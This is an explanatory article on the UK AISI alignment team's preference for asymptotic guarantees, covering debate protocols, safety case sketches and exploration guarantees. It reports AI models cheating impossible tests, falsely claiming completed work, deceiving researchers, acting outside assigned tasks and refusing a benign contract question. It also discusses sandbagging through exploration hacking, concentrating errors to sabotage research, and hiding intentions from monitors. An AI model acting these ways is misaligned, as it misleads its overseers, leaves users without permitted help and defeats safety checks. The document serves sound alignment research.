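# Preferring alignment methods with asymptotic guarantees: the UK AISI alignment team's heuristic

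## What the heuristic says and the case for it over empirical iteration

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Most of its working methods come from experiment, in which developers test a model, find a fault, change the training and test again. In May 2025 the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, published a research agenda that instead favours methods with an "asymptotic guarantee". This is a proof that a training process will yield a stated safety property if the process has enough resources. Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, co-wrote the team's main worked example and has since defended the reasoning.

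The preference is a heuristic, or rule of thumb, for deciding which research to do first, though "heuristic" is not the team's own label. The preference appears in the agenda and in the worked example, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025). Both documents assume some background.

Developers commonly train a model by rewarding outputs that people judge to be good, which works only as long as people can judge them. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to give correct training feedback to a system whose work humans cannot reliably check unaided. In debate, a scalable oversight method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue over a question, a weaker judge (usually a person) decides who won, and training rewards the winner. To save the judge's time, the debaters usually narrow the dispute step by step to a single sub-question,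 and the judge rules only on that. Researchers hope that honest answers win, so that a system becomes more honest as it gets better at debating.

Researchers often divide alignment into an outer and an inner problem. Outer alignment means choosing a reward that matches what the developer wants. Inner alignment means making sure the trained system pursues that objective, including in situations unlike its training. Debate mainly addresses the outer problem.

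A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. A safety case sketch lays out the argument and marks where evidence is missing. The AISI team planned to write such sketches and give the gaps, as well-defined problems, to specialists such as complexity theorists and game theorists. The debate sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Its four claims range from how well training went to how much error the setting can tolerate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment researchers have borrowed the term but tend to justify a system after development, whereas safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. This criticism only partly applies to the debate sketch, because Buhl and colleagues wrote it before any such system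 existed, to find out what research was missing.

### What an asymptotic guarantee is

The agenda defines asymptotic guarantees as proofs that some specification of the system will hold if a process has "enough resources", including the quality of human data, training time and the capacity of the neural network. Such a theorem states that, for a specification S and error tolerance ε, any training run with resources above a threshold R₀ produces a system that meets S in at least a fraction 1 − ε of cases. The theorem need not give the size of R₀, and it does not specify which cases make up the remaining ε. Standard learning theory treats these cases as random, but the agenda notes that a sufficiently advanced model might choose them strategically.

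Buhl and colleagues give a second definition, an argument that high performance during training implies approximate alignment. They note that other researchers call this an "incentives" argument. The two definitions form a chain in which enough resources lead to good play and good play implies honesty. Mathematics about the game mostly supports the step from good play to honesty. The step from resources to good play needs separate evidence, because a model might avoid trying strategies that would earn high reward, which researchers call exploration hacking.

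According to the agenda, evidence from current models alone "may be too weak for sufficient safety", while full formal verification, a mathematical proof of how the finished system behaves, may be too hard to achieve. An asymptotic guarantee requires less than full verification because it concerns the training process and tolerates some errors. Unlike test results, it also gives a reason for the good behaviour that does not depend on how capable the current model is.

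In UK AISI's agenda, a guarantee is one part of a safety case, alongside experimental tests of a model's behaviour and internals. The agenda describes an experiment in which a red team instils bad goals in a model. Other researchers then apply the alignment technique without knowing what the red team did, and measure how much of the bad behaviour survives. UK AISI also acknowledged in the agenda that it was far from a usable guarantee. Theory at the time predicted that debate would not converge to honesty, because of obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can feasibly find.

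### Why testing and fixing may not be enough

The argument against relying on iteration alone has four premises.

The first is that today's evidence comes from systems whose work humans can mostly check. In a June 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving said that developers have seen tolerable behaviour in models that are still below human level in many respects. In debate, for example, people can argue for hours, through dozens of exchanges, but Irving says models lose accuracy after a couple of turns. Experiments with these models therefore don't test the kind of debate the method is designed for.

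Even current systems are becoming harder to check. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on pre-deployment tests, that several properties that make this possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. This is a particular problem for iteration because developers can only fix the faults they see.

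The next premise is that a model's behaviour may change once people can no longer check its work. Irving's example is Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022. Its developers trained it to answer factual questions without racist content, which it did fairly well. When they then trained it to write poetry, it quite readily wrote racist poems. Irving accepts that stronger models probably generalise better, but recalls that Claude Fable, a 2026 model, refused his question about a rental contract as a suspected cyberattack.

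Such anecdotes are weak evidence, but *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) collects firmer numbers from developers' own reports. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely said that it had finished. Impossible tasks are an extreme setting, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but they show that a known fault has persisted despite repeated attempts to train it away. These results do not prove that behaviour will shift sharply above human level, and Irving does not claim to know that it will. He thinks it possible that a model close enough to good behaviour would keep correcting itself as it grew stronger.

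The third premise, that another round may be unable to correct a mistake made at that stage, turns this uncertainty into an argument. Irving contrasts alignment with capabilities. He recalls that while developing the Go program AlphaGo, DeepMind sometimes trained a version that looked superhuman against copies of itself and then lost badly to a human. The developers noticed, changed something and tried again. A capability failure produces a weak model, and somebody eventually notices the weakness. An alignment failure in a superintelligent system could end with the system taking control. If both kinds of failure happened in 20% of attempts, each capability failure would set the developer back a model generation, while a single alignment failure might leave nobody able to try again.

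The last premise is that a theoretical result about the optimum of a training game carries over to stronger optimisers, provided that its assumptions hold. The value of such a result depends on the game, as another of Irving's Go examples shows. A program trained against one fixed, weak opponent will soon learn to beat that opponent with bad moves that a strong player would punish. Irving, once an amateur of about 1-dan, says his own play gets worse when he faces too many weak players.

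Training a policy π against a fixed opponent b aims to maximise P(π beats b). Sound play means maximising the *lowest* value of P(π beats b) over all possible opponents b. A policy can score perfectly on the first measure and terribly on the second, and further training against the same opponent then provides no signal for improving it. More optimisation helps only when the game rewards the right behaviour. Debate avoids part of the problem because the two debaters can improve together. However, the judge does not improve with them, so a guarantee for debate also needs an assumption about how often human judges err.

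Bowkis and colleagues also consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to judge whether the next model is safe. Suppose the agents produce ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). The papers may all rely on the same assumption about how models work. If that assumption is false, all ten seemingly separate pieces of evidence could be invalid.

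Bowkis and colleagues give no figures for this example, but a simple calculation shows how much independence matters. If the odds that the model is safe start out even and each of ten independent papers doubles them, they become 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, and the risk is about 0.1%. If all ten papers repeat the same evidence, the odds are 2 to 1 and the risk is 33%. If the papers are otherwise independent but share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, which would make them all worthless as evidence, the risk is about 5%, roughly fifty times the risk with fully independent papers.

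A theorem has an advantage here because its assumptions are explicit, though its conclusion depends heavily on them. Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, argue that existing scalable oversight methods have no satisfactory way to recombine sub-questions whose uncertainties are correlated, and their paper does not endorse debate either. Their argument reduces confidence in accumulated test results more than it raises confidence in any particular guarantee.

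### The case for continuing to iterate

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* defends the empirical approach against most of these arguments. It proposes that a developer train a model, then audit it with many largely independent methods, such as behavioural tests and inspection of the model's internal workings. If an audit finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the approximate cause, rewinds the training and tries again. The developer also keeps monitoring the model after release. The hypothesis is that this process will probably produce a model without warning signs after a reasonably small number of rounds, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned.

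The essay openly gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety because there may not be time to develop them. Human-level AI researchers might arrive within a couple of years, and the essay argues that theorists are unlikely to learn by then how to predict whether a given attempt at alignment will succeed. A guarantee would be of little use if it came after people had to decide whether to deploy the system. Half a dozen good tests, by contrast, would be hard for a misaligned model to evade. It would have to keep its intentions out of both its written reasoning and its internal representations, and tell real opportunities to misbehave from staged ones, without being much more capable than the people checking it.

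Anthropic could also point out that it had seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing before deployment could not have caught. Its tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 had found reward hacking, where a model earns reward without doing the intended task, and changes to training partly removed it.

The same process seems to have been at work in September 2026. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported OpenAI's confirmation that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Gangwar (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reported that in internal tests the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted outside its assigned tasks. The tests caught a bad model before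 customers could use it, as the bumpers are meant to do. But years of iteration had not stopped a leading developer from producing such a model, and it is unclear what the tests would miss in a model that hid its behaviour better.

Anthropic names two limits on its own approach. The first is that every round of testing and retraining selects slightly for models that pass the tests. A developer with a full set of excellent tests might plausibly run thousands of rounds without harm, but with only two or three tests, a handful of rounds could be too many. The second is that the proposal covers early systems at about the level of human experts, and its main assumptions are likely to start failing for systems that reason much better than people.

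Both camps expect present methods to run into trouble with strongly superhuman systems. By then, Anthropic plans to have AI systems that can be trusted to do research and speed up the remaining safety work. Bowkis and colleagues doubt this will work, even if the agents are not scheming, because so much alignment research calls for judgements that nobody knows how to check.

A more optimistic view holds that if a model is trained on plenty of good behaviour and scaled up, the good behaviour will generalise. Irving attributes this view to Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, with whom he sketched the disagreement on blackboards at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Bowkis and colleagues cite a February 2026 interview with Amodei for the related claim that training on a widening range of tasks will bring skill in other domains, including those that are hard to supervise. They reply that the usual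 examples of success, such as writing, are tasks where people can still tell good work from bad. Some evidence does support the optimistic view. Irving himself points to a recent OpenAI paper in which training on good behaviour generalised in good ways, and he counts such results among his main reasons for hope.

Experiment also has a very good record in machine learning. Irving concedes that AI companies have decades of research in the field, and all their own recent experience, as evidence that it works. He says they may be right and that the world should bet on both approaches. The history of debate gives them some support, because experiments with human debaters, rather than a proof, first exposed the problem of obfuscated arguments.

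Another objection is that alignment is too poorly specified for theorems, because a proof needs a definition of the property to be proved and there is no agreed definition of "aligned". UK AISI responded by starting with honesty, which it considers easier to state precisely and in some cases possible to verify. The debate sketch narrows the target further by leaving out questions that involve value judgements. However, UK AISI still lists a formal definition of honesty as an open problem in its agenda, and says that debate targets correctness for now. The objection therefore applies more strongly to theorems about alignment as a whole than to theorems about correct answers to research questions.

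### Resolution's narrower aim

In June 2026 Irving, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts of the AISI team founded a nonprofit with researchers from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. It launched as Sequent, under the heading "alignment is not on track" (Clark 2026, *Import AI 461*). Two weeks later Irving announced that it would become Resolution, because a formal verification start-up was already called Sequent. The organisation then secured a grant from the funder Coefficient Giving. Resolution puts the total at $160 million, of which $108 million is the base and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs.

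Resolution keeps the idea of asymptotic guarantees. Such guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn from reward by trial and error, but not for neural networks, and the organisation is "not aiming to prove" them there. It aims instead to prove guarantees under certain assumptions about the training process, and to bring alignment practice as close as it can to those assumptions, even if they never strictly hold. Its portfolio also includes experiments and several other lines of theory, any of which could fail.

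This is a substantial retreat from the plainest reading of the 2025 definition. If the assumptions hold only roughly, the theorem no longer guarantees anything about the system a company deploys. It can still help a developer choose between two training methods by showing that one of them fails even under ideal conditions. Irving described the hoped-for results to 80,000 Hours in similar terms. They would identify an obstacle and show that one algorithm gets past it and another does not, and the next step would be to try scaling up the one that works.

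The new organisation, Resolution, also answers the objection that theory is too slow. It expects AI to speed up theoretical work more than experimental work, because proofs can be checked, which gives an AI system a clear target. In its launch post, Resolution writes that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" and cites the recent AI-assisted disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, as a sign that models can now do serious mathematics.

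The reply is that a computer can confirm that a theorem about "honesty" follows from the stated definition, but not that the definition captures what people care about or that the assumptions resemble real training. Bowkis and colleagues class proving a mathematical result as a "crisp" task, with clear criteria for success, and judging what research implies for alignment as a "fuzzy" one.

Resolution largely grants the point. It suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and says that current models lack the judgement of the best human researchers. Irving hopes that people will work on the definitions while machines prove or refute the conjectures that follow from them. Resolution's Agent Foundations team works on basic concepts such as trust and the foundations of game theory. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, one member says that faster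 research with AI was one reason for joining, but that it is unclear how much AI will help.

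## How debate training is meant to limit errors

In their safety case sketch, Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI company using a slightly superhuman language model for research. The model might sabotage the research by faking data or putting false claims in a paper. The company runs two copies. One is an oracle, which discusses research plans with developers but cannot run code. The other is an agent in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send the agent a question that would take a person 5 to 15 days. It works for perhaps 12 hours, with free use of the machines, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre.

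The oracle needs a separate argument, because it could do harm by persuading people. For the agent, the sketch makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate global equilibrium, a state in which neither could gain more than a little reward by switching to any other policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent gives a wrong answer or takes a wrong action in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
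3. Further training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

Establishing the first claim means ruling out exploration hacking, which nobody yet knows how to do. Most of the theory of debate concerns the next step, showing that equilibrium leads to a low error rate.

### The computation that debate imitates

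The company cannot measure the error rate directly, because it has no answer key for the questions that matter. Buhl and colleagues instead compare the agent's answers with those of M, a hypothetical computation that is far too large to run. M includes every argument and counterargument to the maximum depth, with a ruling by a human judge (or a model that simulates one) at the end of every branch. If each claim splits into ten subclaims and the tree is six levels deep, M requires a million rulings, while a debate requires only one because it follows a single branch.

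If the debaters play well, one branch can stand in for the whole tree. If one of the million endpoints is false and the opponent knows which, the opponent steers the debate there and the judge sees the flaw, so the first debater does better to avoid that argument. Buhl and colleagues compare this to Go, where a single game between strong players is evidence about which moves were best, although it follows only one path through the possible games.

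The error bound then requires the agent's answers to match M's, apart from small disturbances that arise because training never reaches an exact equilibrium. It also requires M's answers to be true for most tasks, even when slightly disturbed.

It is unclear whether M finds the truth. Some true statements may have no step-by-step argument that a judge could follow. For example, a good researcher's sense of which experiment will work comes from long experience and may be hard to break into steps. Buhl and colleagues think such cases could be a particular problem in AI research. More worryingly, M might accept something false. A debater could use a word in one sense in one branch and another sense elsewhere, so that every endpoint looks right but the conclusion is wrong. A judge who sees only the endpoints would miss the change in meaning.

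Buhl and colleagues reply that some debate rules already penalize such inconsistency, and they hope later protocols will combine those rules with the one they use, which doesn't penalize it. They also expect that reliable human answers at the endpoints will be hard to get. Theorems about debate therefore show at most that the agent agrees with M, and it remains a hypothesis that M is right.

### Arguments too large to check

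The original theory of debate assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who can find the flaw in any false argument, however large. Between 2019 and 2020, Beth Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI tested debate with people.

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates in which two people who understood a physics problem argued before a judge who did not. One honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the judge must decide whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

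Early free-form debates did not work reliably, even with able judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from their weak points. The researchers then had debaters split their arguments into short claims and argue about one of them. Dishonest debaters exploited vague wording, so the researchers added cross-examination, which seemed to help. It let a debater question a copy of the opponent about an earlier statement.

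Barnes and Christiano (2020) found no fix for the next problem, obfuscated arguments. In *Debate update*, they describe how a dishonest debater can build such an argument without knowing where its flaw lies. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues for it, and repeats this many times. The argument then contains enough false steps to support a wrong answer, scattered among true ones. As far as they could tell, such an argument was possible for every physics question they had studied.

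For example, a fast test can show that a large number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range contains no factors. The opponent can use the test to show that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to identify which one.

The judge cannot distrust every long argument, because honest ones can be long too. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 independent steps and each has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being sound. The debaters can therefore agree almost completely about each step but disagree about the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano mapped out honest arguments and found that the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a final step to rule correctly. They thought this was probably unreasonable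 to expect.

Several years before the experiments, Irving and others had raised the general worry that the best play might take too much computation. The experiments showed that people could easily create this problem in ordinary language, on ordinary questions. The original theorem was correct, but it assumed debaters with unlimited computation, so it did not reveal this practical failure.

### Prover-estimator debate

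The sketch relies on a newer protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) set out in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. In earlier protocols, a debater facing a false argument had to find the flaw. In the new one, that debater (the estimator) only has to give reasonable probabilities, and the other debater (the prover) has to show where they are wrong.

The prover answers a yes-or-no question and the estimator gives its probability that the answer is yes. The prover labels this probability too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into q subclaims whose truth would settle it. The estimator assigns a joint probability distribution to the subclaims, which can represent, for instance, that exactly one of ten is false without identifying which. The prover picks one subclaim and the process repeats down to depth d, where a human judge rules.

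At each level, the protocol draws a set of answers at random from the estimator's distribution and works out what they imply for the claim above. The implied answer is m (1 for true, 0 for false), the probability the estimator gave that claim earlier is p, and the prover's judgment of that probability is s (+1 for too low, −1 for too high, 0 for about right). The prover receives s(m − p) times a weight, and the estimator loses the same amount. The prover therefore gains only by finding an inconsistency and correctly identifying its direction. At the bottom level, the judge's ruling replaces m. The weights grow at each level, so an estimator that answers dishonestly early and honestly later still loses overall. The prover also gets a small initial reward for agreeing with the estimator's first guess.

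Suppose the prover defends a false claim that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, and neither side can tell which one is false. In the old game, an opponent who picked a subclaim at random would miss the flaw nine times out of ten. In the new game, the estimator rejects the main claim and gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent because exactly one of the ten is false. The subclaim the prover picks will probably be true, so the estimator's probability is off by only 0.1. After another obfuscated level, it is off by at most 0.01, and the prover earns very little.

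Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, if it can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable (ρ measures stability, as explained below). They also prove that for any prover, honest or not, some estimator can limit the average reward to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the prover's share of correct answers, plus a small term. A prover that is right 90% of the time can thus earn only about 90% of what an honest prover can secure. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that grows exponentially with q, the number of subclaims at each level, so q has to stay small.

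These results combine into an error bound. Consider an equilibrium in which the prover settles on a policy first and the estimator then responds as well as it can. The prover errs on fewer than 5δ of questions if two conditions hold:

- The prover can answer all the subclaims, and the argument is stable, each on all but a fraction δ/ρ^(d+1) of questions.
- Neither side could gain as much as δ/ρ^(d+1) by changing its policy.

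The requirements are strict. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an error rate of 0.1% requires δ = 0.0002, which makes δ/ρ^(d+1) about 0.0000008. The first condition must then fail on fewer than one question in a million, and training must come within about 0.0000008 of equilibrium, on a scale where the judge's final ruling is worth up to one point. A tighter proof might relax these requirements. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists, because the procedure it uses to construct one needs the true answers at every step and couldn't be run in practice.

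### Stability

An argument is ρ-stable if errors in its subclaims grow by at most a factor of ρ in the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most t, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρt.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of the studies do, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If only 50 out of 99 do, one wrong study is enough, so ρ is 50. An argument with ten subclaims that must all be true has a ρ of 10.

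The protocol needs stability because it cannot distinguish an honest but fragile argument from an obfuscated one and has to reject both. For either kind, the estimator can assign probabilities as though one of ten subclaims were false but it was unclear which. An honest prover can then show only that each probability is off by 0.1. Instability therefore makes debate less useful without making it less safe. Many mathematical proofs are fragile in this way, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking them by computer and using debate for looser evidence.

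Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano wrote that people could trust an argument that stays correct unless it has many flaws, but they believed that many important decisions had no such argument. The theorem for prover-estimator debate formalizes their claim about trustworthy arguments but does not show that such arguments are common. In his June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

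An earlier preprint defined stability with conditional probabilities, which introduced an error into the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and joined as coauthors on the July 2026 revision.

The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen then found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the first debater splits a claim into subclaims and states which are true. The second debater either wins by showing that the argument is too fragile or picks a subclaim to pursue. Suppose the first debater says two-thirds of papers support a conclusion when in fact no more than half do. At least a quarter of the papers it cites must then be false support, so a random pick has at least a 1/4 chance of finding one. Over three such levels, the chance of finding false support every time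 is at least 1/64. About 300 repeated debates would therefore expose the lie 99% of the time, even though the full tree has 970,299 endpoints if there are 99 papers at each level.

This protocol gives a stronger guarantee than the earlier bound, which holds only on average over a set of questions. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy on each question, whatever the opponent does. They also prove that any protocol using human judgement only by asking for rulings needs on the order of ρ^d queries, so handling more fragile arguments will require some knowledge of how those judgements work.

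A second debater may not always be necessary. In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a single AI system commits cryptographically to all the questions and answers used in its computation, and a verifier checks a few at random. This method also works only if the computation tolerates some wrong answers.

### Experiments with AI debaters

Evidence that debate helps real judges is mixed. Buhl and colleagues reviewed the experiments in 2025 and found that debate had improved accuracy when the debaters had information the judge lacked, such as a text the judge could not read. The benefit had not carried over to settings where the debaters had little or no such advantage.

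*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports 5 experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with language models as judges, all using debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped people correct their judgements. Its effects on weaker models ranged from significant improvements to lower accuracy, and most settings showed no gain comparable to that in people. This matters because the sketch uses a model to simulate the human judge during training, and a model that responds to debate differently from a person would reward different arguments.

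*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more encouraging. It compares debate with two other ways for a weak model to grade a stronger one's answers, hearing from a single adviser and seeing only the answer. The results favour debate. The paper also describes a 2025 study of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but success fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

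Models still manage only the couple of useful turns that Irving mentioned, so we can't learn much from any of this about long debates. This matters because the advantage of recursive debate over direct checking comes from going many levels deep.

### From an error rate to a safe deployment

Even a well-trained agent may meet unfamiliar situations after release. In the sketch, the company therefore continues debate training during deployment, so that the agent faces the same pressure to be correct. The company submits every answer and action to debate and retrains the model every k steps. A separately trained checker then debates the finished paper n times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

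Let L be the largest loss that one decision can cause. With a perfect training objective, the total loss after T decisions, compared with an aligned system, grows no faster than Lk√T, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. An error rate of ε′ adds a term Lε′T, which is Lε′ per decision however large T is, so the deployment is acceptable only if L is small.

Buhl and colleagues cannot tell where the reward signal fails, so they assume each error is as harmful as it could be. They argue that sabotaging a paper would require some number Z of bad actions, and that the agent's error rate is too low for it to perform that many in one run.

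This last step needs more than a low average error rate. If a run has 1,000 actions, ε is 0.001 and Z is ten, the agent makes one error per run on average. If the errors are independent, it reaches ten about once in ten million runs. But an agent with the same average could make no errors in nine runs and all ten in the tenth, so that it reaches ten in one run out of ten. An average error rate of ε over n actions guarantees only that the chance of Z or more errors is at most nε/Z. To guarantee a chance of at most one in 10,000 in this example, the company would need an ε of one in a million.

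UK AISI's warning that an advanced model might choose its failures strategically is therefore central to the safety case. The sketch proposes to calculate the expected number of bad actions, but that number is one in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. Resetting the datacentre stops errors from accumulating across runs but does not stop an agent from concentrating them in one run. The stronger theorem by Li and colleagues helps somewhat, because it ensures that lying is not the better strategy on any question, but an imperfectly trained agent can still err.

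A model could also do harm without making errors, by choosing only the correct answers that serve a hidden goal. Pfau and Irving (2025), in *Unexploitable search*, propose a game that pushes the model to vary its choices, so that it cannot steer them all towards the same end. They say it is unclear how well the game works when the players have limited computing power.

The low-stakes assumption fails if one bad action is enough to cause a catastrophe. With the same 1,000 actions and the same ε, the agent makes at least one error in 63% of runs if errors are independent. Buhl and colleagues concede that the assumption probably will not hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They mainly reply that early systems, under careful conditions, could be low-stakes and still do the alignment research needed for later ones. The value of the guarantee would then depend on whether people can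 trust automated alignment research.

They also suggest running debates on candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, which they say would reduce the risk but not remove it. Finally, they argue that a proven error bound should make people more confident that the system is aligned in general, partly because human judges may be less likely to miss severe errors than trivial ones. This argument is plausible, but it abandons the sketch's cautious assumption that every remaining error does as much damage as possible.

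## Exploration guarantees: showing that training has not missed a better strategy

The error bound for debate applies only to debaters near equilibrium, and training might not bring them there. Suppose a debater could raise its average reward from 0.5 to 0.6 by using a certain kind of counterargument, but never tries it during training. Its reward settles at 0.5 and training looks finished. Because the debaters are not near equilibrium, the bound does not apply to them, and their answers may be wrong far more often than it allows.

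### Why training can stop short

In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores several of the model's own answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Training cannot reinforce an answer that never appears, and an answer the model gives with probability p appears Np times on average in N attempts. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case in which all the attempts are identical. One common algorithm compares a group of attempts at the same question, so if they are all the same, none scores above the group's average and the model learns nothing from the reward.

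Training can miss a good strategy because the strategy is hard to find. For example, a winning counterargument might take ten correct steps, and the model might rarely complete them all. Training can also settle in a local optimum, where every small change makes the debater worse but a very different way of arguing would be better. A third possibility is exploration hacking, where the model avoids a strategy it could use so that training does not reinforce it.

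Jang and colleagues formally define exploration hacking by two conditions. First, on some share of the training questions, the model almost never produces the behaviour the developer wants. Second, the model is capable of that behaviour, which it might show on a similar question or after a small change to its weights. The second condition rules out inability, but a model stuck in a local optimum could still meet both conditions without behaving strategically.

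Buhl and colleagues treat exploration hacking as the main obstacle to reaching equilibrium, but call this "mostly a hunch". They have no good evidence against local optima, and only weak evidence that training could find the equilibrium in a realistic time. Efficient algorithms exist for games in which one player commits to a strategy first and all the strategies fit in a table, but a language model's strategies do not fit in one. Buhl and colleagues set aside gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates how training changes its weights, by assuming that the system is not extremely superhuman.

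### What a guarantee would have to show

Buhl and colleagues define an exploration guarantee as evidence that the models are not giving up high reward from strategies they have not tried. Let J(π, b) be the average reward of policy π against opponent b. The forgone reward is then

max over π′ of J(π′, b) − J(π, b),

where π′ ranges over all the policies the debater could have had. A full guarantee would show that this number is below some small limit η for each debater, which is what the theorem means by an approximate equilibrium.

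They prefer this target to detecting "scheming" because nobody has a precise definition of scheming. Forgone reward is precisely defined once the developer specifies the reward, and it covers all three ways of missing a strategy, whatever the model's motives.

Although η is precisely defined, it is hard to measure. In the earlier example of the prover-estimator bound, an error rate of 0.1% required an η of about 0.0000008. If rewards vary from debate to debate with a standard deviation of 0.5, measuring one policy's average reward that precisely would take about 400 billion debates. Developers would also need to know which alternative policy to compare it with. Unless someone proves a less demanding theorem, sampling alone will not show that debaters are close enough to equilibrium.

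The guarantee also helps only if the reward is mostly right. If judges reliably fall for a certain false argument, a debater that explores thoroughly will find it. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this, and their case therefore needs a separate argument about human error.

### Candidate methods

Buhl and colleagues list several early ideas and strongly expect that developers will need new techniques for looking inside the model.

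The simplest idea is best-of-n sampling. Developers have a model they trust attempt the same task n times and measure how much the best attempt improves on a typical one. This gives a rough minimum for what the trained model should be able to find with more training, but it works less well when good strategies are rare. If the trusted model uses a strategy once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of seeing it in 3,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the strategy requires a secret 40-bit password, the chance of guessing it in 3,000 attempts is about 3,000/2⁴⁰, or three in a billion. A trained model that knew the password could use it at once. Sampling from a trusted model can therefore badly underestimate the forgone reward when the trained model knows more.

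Thousands of attempts per question take a lot of compute, so developers could train a second model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. But this predictor's training examples would have to come from strategies that some model eventually found. If every run had missed a strategy, the data would look as if there was nothing left to find.

Developers could also freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, the opponent had little left to gain, and Buhl and colleagues would count this as evidence that the frozen debater was not exploration hacking. However, the same system plays both sides in their sketch, so an opponent that avoided a counterargument in the original training might keep avoiding it in the test. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* suggests a partial remedy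 of training every model in a diverse set on the best attempts that any of them makes. A strategy would then stay hidden only if every model avoided it.

Other methods would use the model's weights. Interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a network do, might produce a heuristic explanation. This is a structured estimate of how the network arrives at its behaviour, and developers could use it to judge whether training levelled off because it reached an equilibrium or because exploration failed. UK AISI says it is unclear whether interpretability will scale well enough to provide a sufficient understanding of advanced models.

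According to UK AISI, learning theory shows when training gets close to the optimum only if everything is convex, meaning roughly that the error surface is a single bowl and every downhill path leads to the bottom. Neural networks don't meet this condition. UK AISI has more hope for singular learning theory, which studies models where many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. One of its tools, the susceptibility, measures how the model would respond to a small change in its training data. Buhl and colleagues suggest using it to search for additional data that would have an unusually large effect on reward, which might indicate exploration hacking. Because the susceptibility measures responses to small changes, it may miss a strategy that is far from the model's current behaviour. Work on singular learning theory has not yet produced a convergence proof for large networks.

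*Eliciting bad contexts* (Irving, Bloom and Korbak, 2025) proposes a more direct search. Suppose a model behaves well in context A but would behave badly in a related context B. The task is to find B, given A and access to the model. In debate, B could be a transcript that includes the counterargument both debaters have been avoiding, after which the current winner starts to lose. Developers could occasionally run a compute-intensive search for such transcripts, then use what it finds to train classifiers that need less compute. They could at least check whether the search had succeeded by running the model on B and looking at the output. In early 2025, Irving, Bloom and Korbak wrote that no approach worked yet.

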